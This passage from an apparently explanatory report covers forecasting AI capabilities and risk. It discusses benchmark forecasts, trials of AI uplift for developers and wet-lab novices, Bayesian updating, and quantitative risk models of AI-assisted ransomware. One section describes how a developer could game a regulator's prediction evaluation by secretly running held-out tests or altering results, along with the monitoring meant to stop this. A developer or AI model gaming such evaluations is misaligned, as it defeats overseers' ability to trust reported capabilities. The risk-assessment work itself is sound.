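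No one may be able to check that guess. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the model's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes 24, so the February estimate doesn't strictly prove the January forecast wrong. A company that asks staff to forecast a score on a test its models have nearly mastered will have the same difficulty, so it should have a harder test ready before it asks.

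### A survey that came close

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate scores comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the results:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
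|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, the test most relevant to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid scrutiny by not reporting high hacking scores. Others thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

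Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives figures for 413 forecasters, of whom 275 answered after the announcement. A forecast of 40 per cent is much less impressive from someone who has already seen a score of 24 per cent. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement, and a company should do the same whenever news arrives partway through a poll.

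The respondents also differed from the institute's panels. They were mostly early in their careers, nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That expectation doesn't seem to explain their accurate forecasts, because respondents who held it did no better than those who expected such machines later.

Some well-informed forecasters were too optimistic about test scores. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath.

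The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas during 2025. These forecasts concerned a developer's safety judgements as well as its test scores, and they were less accurate. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 per cent for the same change in model autonomy, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was:

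(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the error on weapons, where respondents doubted that models would give novices meaningful help, matters most for safety. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

### Predicting whether AI helps

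Forecasters have instead overestimated how much a model would help people in a controlled trial. The best-known case is METR's trial of software developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and compared the times for 246 tasks completed between February and June 2025.

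Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. The researchers also gave detailed descriptions of the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, and paid them according to their accuracy. The economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and the machine-learning experts 38 per cent. But developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

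Yet the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They were still wrong about whether the tools would help, and a company could easily miss an error like this if it checked only whether its forecasters ranked tasks correctly.

METR has since greatly weakened its conclusions about the slowdown. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and that the new ones took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

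METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI was likely to help most. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before.

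The economists and machine-learning experts were still wrong about the tools in the trial. But if later tools do save a third of developers' time, the forecasters' main error will have been timing. This matters for safety decisions because an AI developer that dismissed a forecast of uplift after one disappointing trial could be unprepared for its next model.

METR (2025) considered its finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work more robust than its finding that AI slowed them down. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the trial. If so, showing forecasters how wrong similar predictions have been might make them more careful.

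### How strong the pattern is

Cotra says the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how useful AI is in practice. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports the opposite pattern in her own forecasts for 2025, which were somewhat too high on test scores and far too low on the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The AI Digest respondents also underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used a growth range that went up to tripling, but tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

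Revenue is a poor measure of uplift, though. Customers may pay for a tool because it makes work less tiring, or because they wrongly believe it saves time. OpenAI's higher rating for weapons risks is a closer counterexample, since it concerned help to novices and respondents had thought such a rating unlikely. But the rating was a company's judgement about its own models, and a developer may make that judgement without running a trial with people.

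The evidence that people overestimate uplift comes from two trials, METR's and a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that for the Active Site trial, the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with AI to complete three core tasks, and 5.2 per cent did. Dozens of people made forecasts for each trial, but each had only one main result to predict, and both used models from 2025 or earlier.

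The evidence leans toward people underestimating test scores, but it comes from only a handful of cases: the forecasts for 2022 and 2023, the tournament, the virology study and the recent panel surveys. These cases are not fully independent, because the institute ran most of them and scores on different tests tend to rise together. The AI Digest survey is a substantial exception. People may also pay more attention to surprising results than to forecasts that were about right, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

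A company therefore has good reason to worry that its staff will underestimate the next model's scores, but no basis for adding a fixed number of points to their forecasts. It should also ask staff to forecast scores and uplift separately, because an engineer might correctly predict that a model will outscore virologists on a written test and still be wrong about whether it helps a novice in the laboratory.

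### Testing a developer's predictions

A company can build its own forecasting record by having staff predict test results before it runs the tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, proposes a formal version called a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. It is meant to check whether a developer understands its model well enough to predict the model's behaviour in untested conditions.

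In Chan's main example, a regulator decides whether to approve risky models. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then writes a second set of tests, similar in kind but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one. Someone then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

A developer might test whether its model can find flaws in a dozen web applications, then try to predict the results of a second set of tests. The second set could use different applications, or give the model extra tools that users might add after release. If the developer can't predict those results, it probably can't predict what the model will do for millions of users either.

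The developer could cheat by secretly running the second set of tests before predicting the results. Chan suggests making the predictions in a monitored environment where this is impossible. The regulator could also describe the tests only in outline, or limit the developer's time, computing power and access to the model. But if the limits are too strict, even a developer that understands its model couldn't predict well. And if the developer runs the final tests itself, someone has to make sure it doesn't alter the results to match its predictions. Staff have less reason to cheat when a company runs the exercise for its own use.

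Chan first compares the score with chance. A developer that gets close to half of its yes-or-no predictions right has shown little understanding, and the regulator might require more tests, closer monitoring after release or a delay. The number of tests also matters, because someone guessing at random has about a one in eight chance of getting at least 65% right on 20 tests, but less than a one in 500 chance on 100 tests.

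Chance is also too low a standard when most results are the same. If a model passes 18 of 20 tests, someone who answers "yes" every time scores 90 per cent without understanding anything. Chan's other standard deals with this better because it requires the developer to predict the results more accurately than a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

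A regulator might penalise underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, but then developers would have a reason to predict high scores for everything. To counter this, Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers that repeatedly overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether any of this is worthwhile. A developer that doubts its first results could run more tests. If those also suggest that the model is safe, some surprising results may not matter much. Everyone may also be about equally bad at predicting these results. A poor score would then be weak evidence about a particular developer, and there would be no point in repeating the exercise for every model.

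A company can easily measure how well its staff predict test results. Before a release, its evaluation team could hold back some tests, ask colleagues to predict the results, and only then run them. If staff gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the company could calculate Brier scores and see whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low. After a few models, it would know whether people who had worked with a model predicted its results any better than colleagues who knew only its size and training compute.

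## How a test result changes beliefs about risk

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company runs a test that 80 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones would pass. Passing means completing the tasks, so a pass is evidence that the model is dangerous. These numbers are illustrative.

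Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would pass. Of the 900 safe models, 270 would pass. That makes 350 passes, so a model that passes has an 80 in 350 chance of being dangerous, or about 23 per cent. Of the 650 models that would fail, 20 would be dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability of danger to about 3 per cent.

The general method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

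odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of the same result if it is safe. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. A pass has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2.7 to 9.

If the evaluation team elicits the model's abilities so poorly that half of dangerous models fail, the ratio for a fail rises from 0.29 to 0.71, and a fail lowers the probability only to about 7 per cent. More tests may not help, because a second fail caused by the same poor prompts adds almost no evidence. With good elicitation, a second fail on an independent test of the same quality would bring the probability below 1 per cent.

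A saturated test has a different weakness, which is that a pass barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous. If all dangerous models and 95 per cent of safe ones pass, a pass raises that probability from 10 per cent to only 10.5 per cent.

Nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous, so a company has to estimate these percentages instead of measuring them. The size of any update therefore depends on judgement.

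### The Active Site trial

The most direct evidence of how informed people revise their estimates comes from Active Site's laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training.

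The researchers randomly chose 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks.

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the people with AI also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis of all five tasks together, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

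Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Such errors are common. *Forecasting Social Science* found that, across 66 social science projects with known results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their forecasts still helped predict which effects would be larger.

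Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 per cent for the internet group and 16 per cent for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The evidence for these differences is weak. If virologists were no different from everyone else, a gap as large as the one in their AI-group forecasts would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100. Gaps as large as those between superforecasters and the two expert groups would arise by chance even more often.

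The ranking also depends on what the forecast is for. Superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double a novice's chance of finishing, while virologists' medians imply that it would raise that chance to about 1.3 times the unaided level, which is closer to the 1.4 times in the later analysis. The virologists' main error was overestimating how well novices would do both with and without AI. A company that wants to know the uplift should score forecasts of the ratio between the two groups' success rates separately from forecasts of each rate.

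### How the forecasters responded

Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

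The group's estimate fell by a third, although the median change among the 65 individuals was zero.

Whether such a small update was reasonable depends on what the trial could show. It gave clear evidence against a large gain in percentage points. If AI had raised success to 27 per cent, as the median forecaster expected, about 21 of the 77 people using it would have finished, but only four did.

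The trial was much less informative about whether AI multiplies a novice's chances, because only nine people finished. If AI made no difference, about half of the finishers should come from each group. If it doubled the odds of finishing, about two-thirds should come from the AI group. Four finishers came from the AI group and five from the other, a split only about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still give a doubling about a 30 per cent chance. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

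The outbreak question also covered far more than the trial. Forecasters who mainly feared laboratory accidents, or experts using AI, had little reason to change their estimates after novices struggled. The question was also about 2028, when people will have much newer models than those of mid-2025.

The forecasters whom the results surprised most should have been the most likely to change their minds, but they weren't. Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters lowered their outbreak estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, or 40 per cent of each group. The groups are small and the counts don't show how far each person moved, but they suggest that many forecasters didn't connect their error about the trial with their estimate of the risk.

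The trial may also have understated what AI can do for novices. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), points out that it measured the participants' skill with AI as well as the models' abilities. Many people may be slow to learn the tools, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment was failing. But Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images or used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task.

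*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives more reason to suspect that novices fail to get the most out of a model. Novices who spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology tasks did substantially better with AI, but the models often did even better on their own. If the same happened in the laboratory, the trial's disappointing result is like a model failing a test after weak elicitation, and forecasters were right not to lower their estimates too far. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

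### Updates to results that hadn't happened

Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would respond to a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the AI group finished. It rose to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of the AI group finished and the internet group stayed at 5 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the AI group did. The forecasters evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double it.

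After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. These figures depend heavily on one trial of models that are now more than a year old. Similar panels have underestimated models' scores on written tests several times, including on virology, so this panel may have gone from expecting too much help from AI to expecting too little.

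Forecasters' outbreak estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. Before the trial, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. By the second survey, the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Argument alone narrowed disagreement much less in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants spent months discussing their forecasts in teams and trying to persuade each other, yet experts generally still saw more danger from pathogens than superforecasters did. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, the median biorisk expert ended with a 1.01 per cent chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100, about 84 times the median superforecaster's 0.012 per cent.

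That comparison exaggerates the failure of debate, because the organisers kept this question out of the discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts answered it in the final survey. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific dangers such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Their disagreement about extinction must have come partly from something other than their views on those dangers, so an experiment on one of them might not have changed it.

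The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't settle which group to believe. A company whose safety and product teams disagree about a model could have the same problem. Before it pays for another test, it should ask both teams which results would bring their estimates closer together.

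### Common mistakes with evidence

Officials who read studies of aid programmes have to make similar judgements. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed about 400 government officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw randomly chosen results, and then did it again. Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with the Bayesian rule for combining an estimate with a new result:

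new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + variance of the result)

The variance is the square of the typical error, so k is close to 1 when the result is much more precise than the old estimate. For example, a forecaster might have expected AI to add 15 percentage points to novices' success in the Active Site trial, with a typical error of 10 points. The trial found a difference of −1.4 points, with a typical error of about 4, so k is about 0.87 and the forecaster's new estimate should be just under 1 point. If the trial had been a tenth of the size and found the same difference, k would be about 0.4 and the new estimate about 8 points.

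Vivalt and Coville found that people paid too little attention to this difference in precision. People also became overconfident, with 95 per cent ranges 31 per cent narrower than the Bayesian rule would give. They paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. It would therefore help a safety committee to see "four of 77 and five of 76" alongside any percentages.

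Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. A low score on a weapons-capability test is good news for a developer because it makes a release easier, so its staff might accept one too quickly. The evidence for this bias is mixed, however. Earlier studies found it in beliefs that affect people's self-image, while *Belief updating*, a laboratory experiment, did not find it when the outcomes differed only in how much money they paid. Engineers who are proud of their safety work may be more like the people in the earlier studies, but nobody seems to have tested this at an AI company.

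The strength of a piece of evidence also affects how people misread it. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people single clues about which of two equally likely things was true. People treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were, and treated strong clues as too weak. The switch came at a clue that should raise a belief from 50 to 64 per cent, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This formula fits their answers:

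perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example at the start of this section, a pass should raise the probability from 10 to 23 per cent, and the formula predicts 21, so the bias hardly matters. If a result is 50 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the probability should rise to 85 per cent, but the formula predicts only 57. Ten independent hints, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should together raise the probability from 10 to 15 per cent, but someone who overreacted to each in turn would end up at 21.

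These figures are only a rough guide, because the participants knew exactly how strong each clue was and a safety team never does. But Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news meant little, and too little near the end. A company with an internal market should therefore be wary of sudden price changes on questions that won't resolve for a year.

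It could even test its own forecasts for this. For each question, it adds up the squared changes in the probability and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). For people who update correctly, the two are equal on average. Suppose a forecast that a safeguard will be ready on time goes from 50 per cent to 80, then 40, then 80, and resolves as yes:

total movement = 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.45

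fall in uncertainty = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25

A single question could show this gap by chance, but if the gap persisted across dozens of questions, it would mean staff were overreacting to news.

When participants could buy clues, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A developer might make the same mistake by adding more quick benchmarks when it needs a trial with people. A trial doesn't necessarily cost more than a benchmark. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial required dedicated work from four people for more than a year, and a benchmark is easier to rerun on a new model.

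For questions that stay open for months, it seems best to revise forecasts often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found this habit among the more accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament with over 400,000 predictions. The habit could just reflect following the news closely. But Scientific American reports that when the researchers gave an hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, those forecasters made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate. The training may have improved their accuracy in other ways too.

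A company shouldn't copy the small revisions used in forecasting elections and wars when a major test result arrives. News about those events usually comes gradually, whereas a laboratory trial can deliver months of evidence in one day. Staff could revise their forecasts every week during a test and still make a large change when it ends.

### Writing down the update before the test

Several of these mistakes are easier to catch if people write down, before a test, how each possible result would change their estimate. For the model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, an engineer might write:

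| Result | Chance of this result | Probability that the model is dangerous afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 35% | 23% |
| It fails, and the logs show no problems | 50% | 2% |
| It fails, but the logs show broken tools or refusals | 15% | 6% |

Multiplying each chance by the probability beside it and adding the results should give the engineer's current estimate:

(0.35 × 23) + (0.50 × 2) + (0.15 × 6) ≈ 10 per cent

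If she had written 25 per cent for a pass and 8 per cent for either kind of fail, the total would be 14 per cent. She would then have to raise her current estimate, lower the later ones or change her forecast of the result. If all three rows showed about 10 per cent, the test would be a waste of money for this question.

A written record also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. After a pass, a team that wants to release the model may find faults in a test it accepted the week before. If the third row already lists the faults that would count against the test, colleagues can check the logs for them.

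The case for this practice is mostly indirect, since no one seems to have shown that it makes an AI company's risk estimates more accurate. The trial's organiser, writing for METR, found the forecasts registered in advance a very useful reference point. Without them, experts could have said afterwards that they had always expected novices to fail. The organiser also urges developers to consider in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and to have those safeguards built by the time such results arrive.

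Real results don't always fit the rows. The researchers who planned the Active Site trial assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, but only nine of the 153 participants did. A company that had written that it would halve its risk estimate if there was no significant difference would have treated this result as much stronger evidence than it was. The record should specify how precise a result has to be before it counts, and include a row for a test that turns out to be uninformative.

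People may also fail to update their forecasts as they said they would. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected the risk to rise fivefold once AI matched a top team of virologists. AI had already done so when the panel for the Active Site trial made its forecasts, yet the panel's median was still 0.3 per cent, the earlier study's starting figure. This doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, because the second study asked different people a slightly different question. A company can check whether its own forecasters update by asking the same people again as soon as a condition is met.

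*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, even though many readers thought its commitments were binding. Colleagues should likewise be free to depart from a written update when they learn something new, provided that they record the reason and keep the original.

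Timing also limits the practice. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The organiser therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests run in between. The company may be selling a newer model by the time a result arrives, so the record should also include which later models the result will apply to. The organiser adds that this schedule is safe only if the company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

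## From a test score to a probability of harm

Biosecurity experts raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI matched top virologists on a test. They went straight from a test score to the probability of an epidemic, so nobody can tell which step towards one they expected AI to make easier. A quantitative risk model splits that judgement into smaller ones, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and multiplies the estimates.

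### A small example

Suppose a company wants to know how much damage criminals might do with its new AI model. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Estimate | Without the AI model | With the AI model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
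| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $39.6 million | 3.96 |

The success rate contributes most to the increase. Because the four multipliers combine by multiplication, their logarithms add up, which gives each one a share:

share of the success rate = ln 2 ÷ ln 3.96 ≈ 50 per cent

The number of groups accounts for about 29 per cent, attempts for 13 and damage for 7.

A different estimate may matter most to how uncertain the answer is. Suppose the experts also give a lowest and highest plausible value for each estimate with the AI model. Changing one estimate at a time, and leaving the others as they were, gives these results:

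| Estimate | Plausible range | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 22 to 60 | $29 million to $79 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 to 75 | $33 million to $50 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% to 6% | $30 million to $59 million |
| Damage per successful attack | $400,000 to $800,000 | $29 million to $58 million |

The number of groups now matters most, so a company that wants a better estimate should find out how many criminals would take up this kind of attack. It cannot learn this by testing the AI model.

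For a rare catastrophe, the same multiplication gives a probability. If five groups each make one attempt every ten years and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.005 a year, or about a 0.5 per cent chance of a success in any year.

### A published model of ransomware

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the development of nine risk models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the full workings for one of them. In that model, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in its public-facing software. The group steals the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

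The researchers first estimated the damage without AI. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
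| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the machines remotely | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |

Each of the nine steps has at least a 50 per cent chance of success, but multiplying the nine probabilities gives only a 6.4 per cent chance that the whole attack works. If an AI model raised the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise by a fifth, to 7.7 per cent.

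With 10 groups, 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected damage is about $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are very rough. The researchers arrived at 10 groups by assuming that ransomware services have about 700 criminal partners, then estimating what share were the right size, attacked companies of this kind, both stole and encrypted data, and got in this way. Their plausible range was 1 to 40 groups.

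They checked the result against outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the people in these groups, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. A published estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This gives some reassurance about the scale of the estimate, but it doesn't test the chance of success at any particular step.

### Adding the test scores

Next, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how the estimates would change if criminals had an AI model with a given test score. The two tests were Cybench, the set of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and chose five. The experts then imagined an AI model that could solve a certain task and every easier one.

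The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert made ten estimates for each of five tasks, or 50 in total. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and answered again.

Some of the links between tests and harm are weak. In this model, for example, the size of a ransom payment depends on Cybench scores, because Cybench includes some cryptography and encryption affects a victim's willingness to pay. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this connection is probably slight. They also had no suitable test of how well an AI can deceive people, a skill that matters a great deal in other scenarios such as phishing.

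A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers by calculating the result 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Each time, it picked one expert, drew a value from that expert's range for every estimate, and multiplied the values. Because all the values in a repetition came from the same expert, someone who expected both more attackers and more success produced some very high totals. The results showed how often the damage exceeded any given amount.

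With the best AI models of October 2025, the most common result was around $103 million a year. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. For an AI model that could solve all the chosen tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. These figures come from simulated experts, which the researchers also used for the other eight scenarios.

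The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the difference between the AI models could still be clearer than the totals suggest. An expert who doesn't know whether there are 1 or 40 ransomware groups may be fairly sure that a better AI model would attract a third more of them. A company deciding whether to release an AI model mainly needs to know how much the model would add to the damage, so it should ask experts for the multipliers as well as the totals.

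The researchers assumed that attackers had full use of the AI model's abilities and that defenders didn't respond. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the invented example, the AI model adds $29.6 million a year. If safeguards blocked three-quarters of the model's help to criminals, that figure would fall to $7.4 million. The company could then compare the reduction with the cost of the safeguards, which a capability threshold alone doesn't allow.

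### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of success at each step. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard it was.

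An earlier pilot shows that experts can disagree about how much risk the same test score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), two small groups of experts estimated the chance that criminals could make and deploy malware inside a large company. The starting figure was 25 per cent. The experts thought AI models of the time would raise it to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

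The wide upper range came largely from a split between the groups. For one of the hardest tasks, the three people who answered in one group gave final estimates of 55, 60 and 60 per cent, while the two in the other group both gave 33 per cent. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so they would gain a lot from an AI model that could solve such problems. The other group thought that competition problems were too tidy to resemble real malware work, and that few criminals would know how to use the AI model well.

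A trial that measured how well people attack a realistic network with and without the AI model might settle this disagreement, but more hacking competitions would not. The discussions may have widened the gap between the groups, since one member of the more worried group went from 40 to 55 per cent after hearing colleagues' views. A company that had run only one of these groups would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

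The pilot can't show which view is more common among experts, because only seven people answered every question and two of them were excluded for misunderstanding it.

### Experts simulated by AI

The nine human experts covered just one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one. To estimate the other eight, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. They also ran this simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, which allowed them to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

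The simulated estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower than the human ones. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 91 per cent too low. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

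Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts made some mistakes that we can identify without knowing the answer. They sometimes predicted less damage from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt explained that the model could also solve all the easier ones.

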